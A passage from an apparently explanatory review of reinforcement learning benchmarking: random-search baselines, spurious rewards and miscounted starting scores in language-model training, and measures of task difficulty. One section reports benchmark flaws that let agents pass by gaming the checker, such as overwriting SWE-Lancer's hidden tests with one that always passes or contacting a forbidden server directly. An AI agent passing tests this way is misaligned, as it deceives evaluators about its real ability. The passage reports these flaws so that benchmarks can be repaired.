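Schmidhuber and colleagues noted that a task solvable by guessing with one architecture might still be a useful benchmark for another. In their experiments, the average number of guesses needed to solve Tomita's second grammar rose from 1,511 with one network to 17,953 with another. Someone who trains an unusual controller on CartPole, such as a quantum circuit, could therefore have a real result even though 3% of random linear networks solve the task. To show this, the researcher would have to try random settings for the same kind of circuit and find that they rarely work. The result would then be evidence that the circuit can learn, but not that it is better than a linear policy.

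A record can also matter if somebody wants the solution itself. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators as a Proxy*, give the example of an engineer who has simulated a planned wastewater plant and wants the best controller for it. The engineer can run many copies of the simulator at once, restart it from any state and throw away failed tuning runs. The best controller would be just as useful if random guessing had found it.

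Nobody needs a controller for CartPole, so researchers can only use it as a proxy for learning in the real world, where there is one environment and mistakes have consequences. Vandergrift and colleagues argue that the pressure for high scores makes researchers forget this restriction. The algorithm PQN, for instance, learns quickly by practising in up to 1,024 copies of a task. Vandergrift and colleagues found that it was much slower on a simplified Atari game with one copy than with 128. A speed record set with many copies is weak evidence of how fast the method would learn on a single real machine.

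Most records on CartPole fit neither case. Low compute requirements, familiarity and usefulness for debugging are good reasons to run an experiment there, but they apply equally whether the new method comes first or last. Patterson and colleagues recommend using such tasks to show that nothing is obviously broken, and demonstrating a method's advantage in a setting where the method is clearly useful and the researcher can explain why.

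## Does the same error occur when reinforcement learning trains language models?

Developers now use reinforcement learning to make language models better at mathematics, programming and other work that a program can check. Researchers also claim records for this training, usually as percentage points gained on a set of test problems. Before the training starts, however, the model has already learned from a huge amount of text and can solve many of the problems, so the reported gain depends on how carefully the researchers measured its initial ability.

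### Learning from checkable answers

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model is the policy, the text so far is its observation, the next token is its action, and one complete answer is an episode. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program compares the final answer with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

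Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and answer *i* with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

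The simple baseline here is the same model before this training, and papers report

$$\text{gain} = \text{score after training} - \text{score before training}.$$

Any error in the score before training carries over into the measured gain. Suppose a model often solves a problem but writes the answer in a form that the checking program doesn't recognise. Training will quickly teach it the expected form, and its score will jump even if its mathematics hasn't improved. A better prompt might have raised the score as much without any training.

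### Rewards from a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much the reward matters. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, with five rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It scored 49.4% before training.

| What earns the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
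| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

The coin toss carried no information about which answers were right, yet it produced a gain almost three quarters as large as correct rewards did. Someone who tested a new reward only on this model could have reported a 20-point gain to which the reward contributed nothing. The same problem arose with offline agents that learned to hop even though their rewards were wrong.

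The effect mostly did not appear in other model families. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with the uninformative rewards, and the OLMo models gained significantly only with correct rewards. Even the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, which improved when rewarded for wrong answers, didn't clearly benefit from coin-toss rewards. Shao and colleagues also tried two published methods, one that rewards majority answers and one that trains on a single problem. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but often produced no gain on other families.

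The results also depended on the test. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, training with random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points, and training with correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 edition, written after all the models' training data cutoffs, correct rewards produced clearly larger gains than the other rewards, which changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

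### Why random rewards can help

Part of the explanation is that, before training with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in its reasoning in 65% of its answers. It could not run the code, so it had to predict the output. The answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and the others only 28.0%. After the training, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6%.

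If each kind of answer had kept its original accuracy, that change would have raised the score to

$$0.956 \times 60.9 + 0.044 \times 28.0 \approx 59.5,$$

a gain of about 10 points. The habit therefore seems to explain a good part of the improvement but not all of it. Shao and colleagues mention less repetition in the answers as another possible cause.

Rewards assigned by coin toss can strengthen a habit even though the advantages average out to zero. Shao and colleagues attribute this to *clipping*, a rule that limits how far an update can move the model. Good rewards stop raising a token's probability once it has risen by a set proportion, and bad rewards stop lowering it once it has fallen by that proportion. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.9 stops falling at 0.72 but can rise to 1, because its ceiling would be 1.08. A probability of 0.01 stops rising at 0.012. Random rewards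 can therefore favour what the model was already likely to write.

When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, though scores in some runs still rose or fell by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a problem with two equally good actions. GRPO drifted towards whichever action the starting policy preferred, while REINFORCE, an older and simpler method, behaved as expected.

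*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gains. It attributes them to the strength of the model, because random rewards reinforce fewer wrong answers when the model is usually right. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) attributes the gains to test problems that leaked into the training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. On a benchmark free of such leaks, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* describes a circuit inside the model that retrieves memorised solutions after this kind of training. If leaked problems are the main cause, the model is taking a shortcut similar to replaying a memorised sequence of joystick moves in an Atari game.

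These studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, treats the question as open. All three explanations start from something the model had before the training, and for judging a record, that matters more than which explanation is right.

### Starting scores that were too low

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely discussed papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*. They compared each paper's starting scores with the developers' official figures or with standardised tests of the same models. In most of the papers the starting score was much too low, and in several the trained model scored lower than the untrained one did under a proper test. The likely faults were unsuitable settings for the randomness of the output, answers that the checker failed to read,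 or a lack of examples showing the expected format.

The standardised scores came from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which Prabhu co-wrote. Under its procedure, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% on MATH-500 without further training, almost 15 points above the starting score in *Spurious Rewards*.

Shao and colleagues had themselves found simple ways to raise that score. Making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the score to 64.4%. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team, meaningless placeholder text added 19.4 points. The table subtracts each of these starting scores from the scores after training, which were 78.5% with correct rewards and 70.8% with random ones.

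| Test of the untrained model | Starting score | Gain, correct rewards | Gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in *Spurious Rewards* | 49.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| Standardised test | 64.3 | 14.2 | 6.5 |
| Answer begins with the Python sentence | 64.4 | 14.1 | 6.4 |
| Placeholder text in the prompt | 68.8 | 9.7 | 2.0 |

Placeholder text thus raised this model's score nearly as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards. The lower rows aren't strict comparisons, because a better prompt might also raise the trained model's score.

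*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) is another of the seven. It trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single problem and reported a rise on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, or 37.6 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a starting score of 51.7%, which reduces the gain to 21.9 points. The abstract of the version presented at the NeurIPS conference counts only 8.6 points as improvement beyond format correction, so learning the expected format accounts for the other 29. Averaged across six mathematics benchmarks, the gain is 18.1 points, of which 7.0 are beyond format correction.

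The one-example study also calls for caution because it reports the stage of training with the best average on those same six benchmarks, which favours lucky fluctuations, and because the instruction-tuned version of the model scored 73.4% without the new training. Training on about 1,200 problems also led to 73.6%, so one problem can evidently bring out most of the improvement that a larger training set does, but much of that improvement is in format.

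### Objections and replies

A reader of *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, found the 49% quite believable because Qwen's own report gives the model only 55.4%. The critics replied that the 55.4% is for the full MATH collection, not the 500 problems in question, and that two other papers had measured 63.6% and 64.8% on those 500.

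The reader's other, stronger objection was that Chandak and colleagues had not run the trained models through the better test. That test might add 15 points to every score and leave the gains unchanged. The critics replied that, as far as they knew, the trained models weren't publicly available. Their comparison therefore shows that the published gains are unreliable, but not how large the true gains are.

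Hochlehnert and colleagues tested some trained models and their starting model in the same way. Three versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained by reinforcement learning scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, against 64.3% for the original. This gain of 12 to 15 points is real, but only about half of what *Spurious Rewards* reported for rewarding correct answers. On AIME 2025, the same three models scored between 7.8% and 10.7%, and the original scored 8.7%. These differences mean little because the test has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

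The *Spurious Rewards* team maintained that their results hold under several prompts. Some of their conclusions also survive a wrong starting score. Subtracting the gain from random rewards from the gain from correct rewards gives

$$29.1 - 21.4 = 7.7 \text{ points},$$

and the starting score cancels out. The comparison is between two trained models under the same test, so it still shows that most of what correct rewards achieved on this model didn't depend on their being correct. The revised abstract of *Spurious Rewards*, from February 2026, is also more cautious about ability than the first version, and describes the gains from random rewards as ones that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". In a summary for the ICML conference, the team recommends adding such rewards to future experiments as a control.

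### Random rewards as a probe

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this control to study models. They took copies of OLMo-2, an open model, saved at different points in its original training, and trained each copy with correct and with random rewards. The tasks were newly generated arithmetic word problems, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. The table shows three of the copies.

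| Training text read so far | Starting score | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | Near zero | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3,896 billion tokens | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| 5 billion tokens into the next phase | 13.5% | Large | 26.8 |

The next phase, mid-training, uses a smaller selection of high-quality text. Mao and colleagues call the three stages dormant, receptive and autodidactic (self-taught). At the receptive stage, the model could barely solve any problems, but correct rewards taught it to solve most of them, while random rewards had little effect. A record at that stage would therefore be good evidence that the reward matters, but a large gain at the autodidactic stage would not be enough on its own.

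Results at the last stage vary widely. Four of the eight runs with random rewards reached between 59.0% and 77.5% and produced most of the average gain. Across the twelve copies from mid-training, the mean effect ranged from an 11.8-point loss to the 26.8-point gain, and only three copies gained more than 10 points on average. This variation may help explain why Shao and colleagues saw no such benefit on OLMo.

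Mao and colleagues also used the probe to test earlier explanations. They trained two copies of the model, one from just before mid-training and one from just after it began, on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later copy gained 4.5 points in one experiment and 13.7 in the other, while the earlier copy gained 0.6 and 2.9. The quality of the answers can't explain the difference, because both copies learned from the same answers. Leaked test problems can't explain gains on new arithmetic either, though they may still contribute to gains on MATH-500.

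In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. One copy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real problems. When they also removed the instruction, no run got above 23%. The instruction alone was apparently enough to draw out behaviour that random updates could strengthen.

The 68.5% figure came from the best of 32 runs, and picking that run requires knowing the test's correct answers. Picking the best of many random changes is a form of random search, like guessing a controller's weights many times and keeping the best set. Average gains don't depend on this selection, so they better measure what random rewards do by themselves.

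### Training on the test itself

Researchers normally keep the test problems out of training, so that a high score shows a skill that carries over to new problems. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, asked whether this separation still tells them anything. They trained one model on a benchmark's training problems and another, the "oracle", directly on its test problems, and tested both on the latter. The *Oracle Performance Gap* is

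$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{oracle}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{oracle}}},$$

where each *P* is the share of test problems solved at the first attempt. A gap of 25% means that the ordinary model reached three quarters of the oracle's score. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, and the gap when the same model instead learned to imitate worked solutions.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on training set | Trained on test set | Gap | Gap with imitation |
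|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.80 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.05% | 34.58% |
| GSM8K | 88.40 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.16% | 4.66% |
| DeepScaler | 35.70 | 42.36 | 42.64 | 0.66% | 36.04% |

Models trained with reinforcement learning gained practically no advantage from seeing the test in advance. Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can no longer be used to distinguish a method that generalises from one that has merely fitted the data. They found a similarly small advantage with another algorithm, a Llama model and several sets of questions outside mathematics.

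The result may reflect the training more than the benchmarks. A model that had memorised the test would score close to 100%, but the oracle still failed a quarter of the MATH problems it had trained on. GRPO can't learn from a problem the model never solves, because every answer gets a reward of zero. The training may mainly have made existing skills more reliable, and one set of problems may do that about as well as another. The finding that a tenth of the MATH training set was enough to reach 73.64% is consistent with this.

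Imitation is also an awkward comparison because its large gap partly reflects training that damaged the model. On MATH, imitation lowered the model's score from 68.80% to 42.00%, and even imitation on the test set left it at only 64.20%. Chen and colleagues argue that leaked problems can't explain the small gap under reinforcement learning, because the trained models beat the untrained ones. That argument is weak because random rewards can also raise a model's score.

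The average score also hid differences between models. When the researchers trained five models, each on MATH problems of a different difficulty level, their overall averages were nearly the same, but the models trained on easy problems did much worse on hard ones.

### Agents that do nothing

For language models that use tools, the missing baseline can be as simple as one from Atari. τ-bench tests agents on customer service tasks, in which they look up and change records for customers. Some requests are impossible by design, such as changing a ticket when the rules forbid it, and the right response is to refuse. The checking program counts such a task as solved if the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that does nothing passes.

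An agent that returns empty responses also leaves the database unchanged. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, had scored 35% on the airline tasks. The empty agent scores higher on the airline tasks for the same reason that never serving is the best constant action in Atari Tennis.

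A review of ten popular benchmarks found flaws in how seven set their tasks and in how seven judged success. On 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent could pass by printing the whole database, because the checker only looked for the right text somewhere in the reply. In SWE-Lancer, a test of paid programming work, an agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs by overwriting the hidden tests with one that always passes. Flaws can also lower scores. In the browser section of OSWorld, changes to real websites had broken 13 of 46 tasks, which lowered one agent's score by 28 points.

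Zhu and colleagues repaired CVE-Bench, where agents try to exploit real-world vulnerabilities in web applications. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause only if a hidden fact is true, and learns the fact from the delay. The original checker looked for the pause command in the database's log, but the command can appear there without running, and this inflated scores by 32.5%. In another task, the agent had to trick the application into contacting a forbidden server. Every trial run passed, which made the researchers suspicious, and they found that agents could contact the server directly. Closing that route cut success rates by 10%. Together, the repairs removed 33 percentage points of overestimated performance.

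The paper diagnoses the problem in τ-bench and offers general rules, such as requiring an end state that an agent can't reach by a trivial action. A checker could also require the agent to look up the ticket and give the customer the right reason for refusing. Until a benchmark has such a check, the empty agent's score is the real baseline for judging other agents.

### Hard problems, capable models

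The do-nothing agent closely resembles random guessing on CartPole, because in both cases a policy with no relevant ability passes. The mathematics experiments resemble CartPole only in having a weak baseline. A competition problem can be hard even if Qwen2.5-Math-7B can already solve it. A language model with random weights would produce gibberish, and the skill that a better prompt reveals came from long and expensive earlier training.

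Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, in *MATH-Beyond*, found that models can solve nearly all of MATH-500 and AIME 2024 before reinforcement learning if they get enough attempts, such as 1,024 per problem. They conclude that current training mostly makes models more likely to use solutions they could already find. As with guessing weights, many attempts make up for a small chance *p* of success on each one. At *p* = 0.5%, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts is over 99%, so a model would count as able to solve a problem even if it failed 199 times out of 200, which is too often to rely on. Raising *p* from 0.5% to 80% is useful even if the model could already produce every step of the solution.

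Allowing so many attempts can also make a model look more capable than it is. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picks numbers at random has a *p* of 0.1% and would "solve" about 64% of the problems in 1,024 tries. Random guessing helps less on MATH-500, where many answers are fractions or formulas.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mirage or Method* that whether a surprising result holds can depend on how well the model already fits the task. The receptive copy of OLMo-2 shows that reinforcement learning can also produce large gains that depend on correct rewards. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models and modest amounts of training, and Shao and colleagues limit their claims to that scale. The evidence doesn't show how much of the largest models' recent progress came from skills they already had.

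## Can the difficulty of a task be measured before methods are compared?

Researchers have usually discovered that a benchmark is easy only after others had published records on it. If they could measure difficulty beforehand, they could leave out tasks that don't distinguish between methods, and readers could judge how much a high score means. Designers of benchmarks with graded levels also need such a measure, at least to put the levels in the right order. Several candidate measures use random policies, short lookahead, tasks with known solutions or human players, but so far each captures difficulty only for a particular kind of player.

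### Harder for whom?

Two of Gym's classic control tasks show why it is hard to measure a task's difficulty with a single number. For *Policy Information Capacity*, Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues trained standard learning methods on Pendulum and on the continuous version of Mountain Car. SAC solved Pendulum with all four settings they tried, but on Mountain Car it scored 0 with three of them and 19 with the fourth, where 90 counts as a solution. One version of PPO solved Mountain Car with 95.9 but averaged −1,152 on Pendulum, far below the −635 of the best network that Oller and colleagues had generated at random. Which task looks harder therefore depends on whether SAC or that version of PPO is used.

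Difficulty also depends on the form of the policy. On continuous Mountain Car, random guessing succeeded only when the policy network had two hidden layers. The reward matters too. Suppose an agent has to press the right one of two buttons 20 times in a row. The best policy is the same whether the agent is rewarded for every correct press or only after the twentieth. If every correct press earns a point, the agent can learn each press separately. If the only reward comes after the twentieth, random play earns it about once in a million episodes.

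Furuta and colleagues also scored 13 tasks by the average result of many learning methods and, separately, by the average result of random policies, with both scaled to the range of possible returns. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.14. On Hopper, for example, the learning methods averaged 62% of the range and the random policies less than 1%. A task that is hard for random policies may therefore be fairly easy for learning methods.

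### Information in random policies

Furuta and colleagues tried to predict learning algorithms' results from random policies alone. They gave each policy random weights, ran it for many episodes without training, and measured how much knowing which policy played an episode helps to predict the episode's return.

The calculation uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. If a quantity takes its possible values with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, its entropy is

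$$H = -\sum_b p_b \ln p_b,$$

which is 0 when the outcome is certain and $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, for a fair coin. *Policy information capacity* (PIC) is

$$I(R;\Theta) = H(R) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(R \mid \Theta=\theta)\big],$$

where *R* is the return and $\Theta$ the policy's weights. In words, it is the uncertainty about the return when the policy is unknown, minus the average uncertainty that remains once the policy is known. PIC is high when policies differ from one another and each performs consistently. A learner can then easily tell better policies from worse ones, so a high value should mean an easy task.

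*Policy-optimal information capacity* (POIC) replaces the return with a yes-or-no variable *O*, which stands for "this episode was optimal":

$$I(O;\Theta) = H(O) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(O \mid \Theta=\theta)\big].$$

An episode with return *r* counts as optimal with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\eta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the best possible return. The temperature $\eta$ sets how quickly this probability falls as the return drops, and Furuta and colleagues choose the value that makes POIC largest.

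The table works through four small tasks, each with two equally likely policies and a best possible return of 200.

| Policy A's return | Policy B's return | PIC | POIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 200 | always 10 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 200 in 90% of episodes, otherwise 10 | 10 in 90% of episodes, otherwise 200 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 200 or 10, equally often | 200 or 10, equally often | 0 | 0 |
| always 20 | always 10 | 0.69 | 0.0002 |

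In the third task, the choice of policy makes no difference, so both measures are zero. In the last task, the policies are easy to tell apart but both are poor, so PIC is as high as in the first task, while POIC is almost zero.

On the 13 benchmark tasks, with 56,000 random policies for each, POIC had a correlation of 0.81 with the learners' average scores, and still 0.78 after the researchers removed the three tasks with the highest values. PIC's correlation was in the wrong direction, at −0.30. PIC was higher for Humanoid (2.79) than for CartPole (1.23), which would make Humanoid the easier task. This is probably in part because CartPole returns are whole numbers no higher than 200, while Humanoid returns can take any value, so many more distinct returns are possible.

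POIC also misranked some tasks, including continuous Mountain Car, which it ranked third easiest although the learners' scores put it tenth. Neither measure reliably predicted which network would train best on a given task. On Walker2d, the correlation between PIC and PPO's results across seven networks was 0.78 with one way of drawing the weights and −0.97 with another.

### Six tasks in a known order

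A set of 13 unrelated tasks is a weak test of difficulty measures because nobody knows the tasks' true order of difficulty. Nkhumise and colleagues built six tasks whose order is hard to dispute. In each, a simulated robot arm on a horizontal plane has 50 steps to bring its tip to a random target. The tasks use three arms. The first has a single 1-metre link, the second has a single 1.65-metre link, and the third has two links of 0.95 and 0.70 metres, which also total 1.65 metres. Reaching the target should get harder from the first arm to the third, because a longer link turns the same error in the joint angle into a larger error at the tip, and a second joint makes the movement harder to coordinate.

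Each arm comes with two kinds of reward. The dense reward subtracts the squared distance to the target and a penalty for effort at every step. The sparse reward is 0 when the tip is within 5 centimetres of the target and −1 otherwise. Dense rewards should make learning easier because they give the agent feedback on whether it is getting closer.

SAC's learning curves, from five runs per task, confirmed the expected order. On the two-link arm with sparse rewards, SAC failed until the researchers added hindsight experience replay, a technique that treats the point the arm reached as if it had been the target. They then drew 10,000 random networks for each task, ran each network for 500 episodes and computed both measures, which should be higher for easier tasks.

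| Reward | Arm | PIC | POIC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | One link, 1 m | 4.005 | 2.628 |
| Dense | One link, 1.65 m | 4.153 | 4.105 |
| Dense | Two links | 4.200 | 0.725 |
| Sparse | One link, 1 m | 0.085 | 1.958 |
| Sparse | One link, 1.65 m | 0.071 | 1.197 |
| Sparse | Two links | 0.046 | 0.946 |

With dense rewards, PIC ranked the three arms in reverse order, with the two-link arm as the easiest. POIC correctly ranked the two-link arm as the hardest but rated the longer single-link arm as easier than the shorter one. It correctly rated both single-link arms as easier with dense rewards than with sparse ones, but it rated the two-link arm as easier with sparse rewards. With sparse rewards, both measures ranked the three arms correctly.

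When the researchers also placed an obstacle in the way of the two-link arm with dense rewards, SAC learned more slowly and ended with lower returns. PIC fell to 3.671, as expected for a harder task, but POIC rose from 0.0007 to 0.021, the highest value of all. A collision carried a 1,000-point penalty and ended the episode, so the returns fell into two bands. POIC may have reflected how consistently a policy avoided the obstacle, which is much easier than reaching the target.

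### Why the rankings went wrong

Nkhumise and colleagues suggest two causes. First, random weights cover a fixed region of the possible policies, and where good policies are rare, that region contains mostly bad ones. Second, a learning method moves through the space of policies and explores the task as it trains, and neither measure accounts for this. Furuta and colleagues had already said that the main limitation of their approach was its dependence on the chosen distribution of weights.

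This explanation fits POIC fairly well. POIC's values for the six original tasks are all below 0.005, so it mostly compares policies that are far from optimal, as in the last row of the two-policy example. The explanation is less convincing for PIC, because the plots of the same random policies did show that the two-link arm was harder. PIC therefore seems to have lost information that was in the data.

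Binning could be responsible. To estimate the entropies, the researchers divided the range of returns into 100,000 bins and counted how many episodes fell into each. But every policy played only 500 episodes, so its estimated entropy can't exceed $\ln 500$, or about 6.2, however unpredictable its returns are. The entropy for all policies together rests on five million episodes and can reach $\ln 100{,}000$, or about 11.5. Suppose all the policies had the same returns, spread evenly over the bins. Knowing the policy would then reveal nothing, and PIC should be zero. The estimate would instead be about

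$$\ln 100{,}000 - \ln 500 \approx 5.3,$$

which is more than any value in the table.

This ceiling seems to matter in Furuta and colleagues' data. With 1,000 episodes per policy, the estimated entropy can't exceed 6.91, and on Pendulum it averaged 6.81. For the arms with dense rewards, the differences in PIC could therefore partly reflect how widely returns vary overall, regardless of how much the policy affects them.

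With sparse rewards, only 51 returns are possible, from −50 to 0. This reduces the error to about 0.05 at most, and PIC got the order right. However, 0.05 is still as large as the smallest of the three values. Nkhumise and colleagues checked their results by resampling the data, which would not reveal this kind of error. They also tried other networks and weight distributions, but report no test with fewer bins or more episodes per policy, either of which could settle the question.

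The scale of the rewards is less likely to explain the PIC results, because PIC's bins stretch to fit the observed returns. When Furuta and colleagues multiplied a distance reward by ten on Reacher, another task with a robot arm, PIC changed by less than 1% and POIC by about 3%. But POIC stays this stable only if a new temperature is chosen for each task, and Nkhumise and colleagues do not say how they set theirs. If they used one temperature throughout, the scale could have affected POIC's order, since squared distances can be 2.7 times as large for the longer arms as for the short one.

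The Reacher results also show that a sparse reward is not always harder. When a wide area around the target counted as success, POIC indicated that the sparse reward was easier than the dense ones, and PPO scored slightly higher with it relative to the possible range. With a somewhat smaller area, POIC still indicated that the sparse reward was easier, but PPO did clearly worse with it than with the dense ones. The 2021 data therefore already contained the kind of error that Nkhumise and colleagues found.

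### Looking a few moves ahead

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) instead defines a task's difficulty by the work a very simple planner has to do. At each step of the episode, the planner tries every possible sequence of *k* actions. It runs each sequence *m* times, playing at random afterwards until the episode ends, and averages the returns. It then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average and moves on to the next step.

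With *A* possible actions and episodes of *T* steps, the planner needs about

$$T^2 A^k m = T^2 A^{\,k+\log_A m}$$

steps of play. The *effective horizon* is the smallest exponent that works,

$$H = \min_k\,(k+\log_A m_k),$$

where $m_k$ is the number of random playouts at which the planner has at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. With three actions, one step of lookahead and 81 playouts, $H = 1 + \log_3 81 = 5$.

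In the two-button task with a single reward at the end, the planner needs hundreds of thousands of random playouts to tell that the first correct press was better, and the effective horizon is about 20, the full length of the task. With a point for each correct press, about 20 playouts per choice are enough, and the effective horizon drops to about 5. Giving all those points at the end of the episode doesn't change either number, because the planner only compares totals.

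To test the idea, Laidlaw and colleagues prepared 155 tasks without randomness: 67 from Atari games, 55 from Procgen (a set of computer-generated video games) and 33 from MiniGrid (small grid worlds). They shortened the episodes to between 10 and 200 steps and used a program to list every state, tens of millions in the largest tasks, so they could compute the optimal policies exactly. In 104 of the 155 tasks, an agent acts optimally by always choosing the action that would be best if it played at random afterwards.

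| Is the best action before random play always optimal? | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO thus succeeded on 77% of the tasks with this property and 29% of those without it.

The effective horizon predicted with 86% accuracy whether PPO would find an optimal policy within five million steps, and did equally well for DQN. Always predicting success would have been right in 61% of cases for PPO and 75% for DQN. The 86% is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the cutoff that worked best on these same tasks. Among the tasks each method solved, the rank correlation between predicted and actual training time was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN. Predicting one method's training time from the other's was about as good, with a correlation of 0.77.

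The predicted times were rough, typically off by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN. In the first 50 steps of Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2, which corresponds to about 180 million steps of play, but PPO and DQN needed fewer than 1.5 million. The prediction is still far closer than the theoretical worst case of more than $10^{25}$ steps.

The measure was less successful at predicting how much faster agents would learn when given extra rewards along the way. Across 77 modified MiniGrid tasks, the correlation between the predicted and actual effect was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. A simpler measure, which ignores any reward beyond a fixed number of steps, had a correlation of 0.70 for DQN but only 0.20 for PPO.

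The main result seems to hold when tasks include random events. A sequel, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), added sticky actions to the same tasks and replaced the planner with SQIRL, a learning method that uses the same short lookahead but can react to what happens. In more than half of the tasks, choosing the action that does best when followed by random play still earned at least 95% of the optimal return. SQIRL found an optimal policy in 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and in none of those where both failed.

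Random exploration is enough for a task with a short effective horizon, so a record on such a task is weak evidence for a cleverer way of exploring. The task may still be hard in other ways, because the measure does not account for generalisation, the ability to apply what worked in one situation to similar ones. A method may need this ability to cope with unfamiliar screens.

Researchers cannot compute the effective horizon exactly for a task with too many states to list, but they can still run the planner on it. Laidlaw and colleagues did this on seven full-length Atari games without randomness. The planner beat both PPO and DQN on two games, and at least one of those algorithms on three more. It produces a fixed sequence of actions without using the screen image, so its success on a game also shows that an agent can do well there by memorising actions.

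### Building a task from its solution

Knowing the best possible return helps even without a measure of difficulty. If the best method scores 90, it is nearly perfect when the maximum is 91 and poor when it is 900. A robot with continuous joint angles has too many states to find the best return by listing them all, but a designer can work backwards by choosing an optimal solution and deriving a task that it solves. Control theorists call this *converse optimality*. Earlier work applied it to systems without randomness, and *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality* (Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues, 2026) extended it to systems with noise.

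In their tasks, the state changes according to

$$s_{k+1} = f(s_k) + g(s_k)\,a_k + w_k,$$

where *f* describes how the system moves by itself, *g* the effect of the action, and *w* is normally distributed noise. The agent pays a cost at every step and tries to keep the total low. With a single state variable, the designer might set the cost to $Qs^2 + Ra^2$ and decide that the lowest possible total cost from state *s*, with later costs discounted, should be $Ps^2$ plus a constant for the noise. This works if *f* satisfies

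$$(P-Q)\,s^2 = \frac{\gamma}{1/P + \gamma g^2/R}\,f(s)^2.$$

With $P=2$, $Q=R=g=1$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, one solution is $f(s) = 1.247s$. Without any action, the state grows by about a quarter at every step, and the best action is $a = -0.802s$. Without noise, an agent that starts at $s=10$ incurs a total discounted penalty of at least $2 \times 10^2 = 200$. If a learned policy incurs 230, its *optimality gap* is 30, or 15%. An ordinary benchmark only shows which method did better, so it cannot provide this figure.

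The example also shows that a task with a known optimum can still be trivial, because a linear policy with a single weight solves it. With several state variables, designers can make the system and its best policy nonlinear without changing the best possible score. They would still have to try simple policies to find out whether the new task is hard.

These tasks leave out much of what makes other benchmarks difficult. The agent observes the whole state, the noise is normally distributed, the action enters the equation linearly, and the lowest possible cost varies smoothly with the state. Robots whose feet hit the ground and games the agent sees only as images do not fit this description.

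Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, relax several of these conditions by allowing other kinds of noise, motors with a nonlinear response, and tasks where the best action changes abruptly. For tasks with hidden information, they compute the best result an agent can achieve from its own observations, because a comparison with a policy that sees everything would count the missing information as a failure to learn. Their examples include robot arms, vehicles and tasks modelled on a quadrotor drone. The designer must still write down the optimal solution in advance, and a ranking on such tasks may not carry over to tasks where nobody can do that.

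### Testing tasks on people

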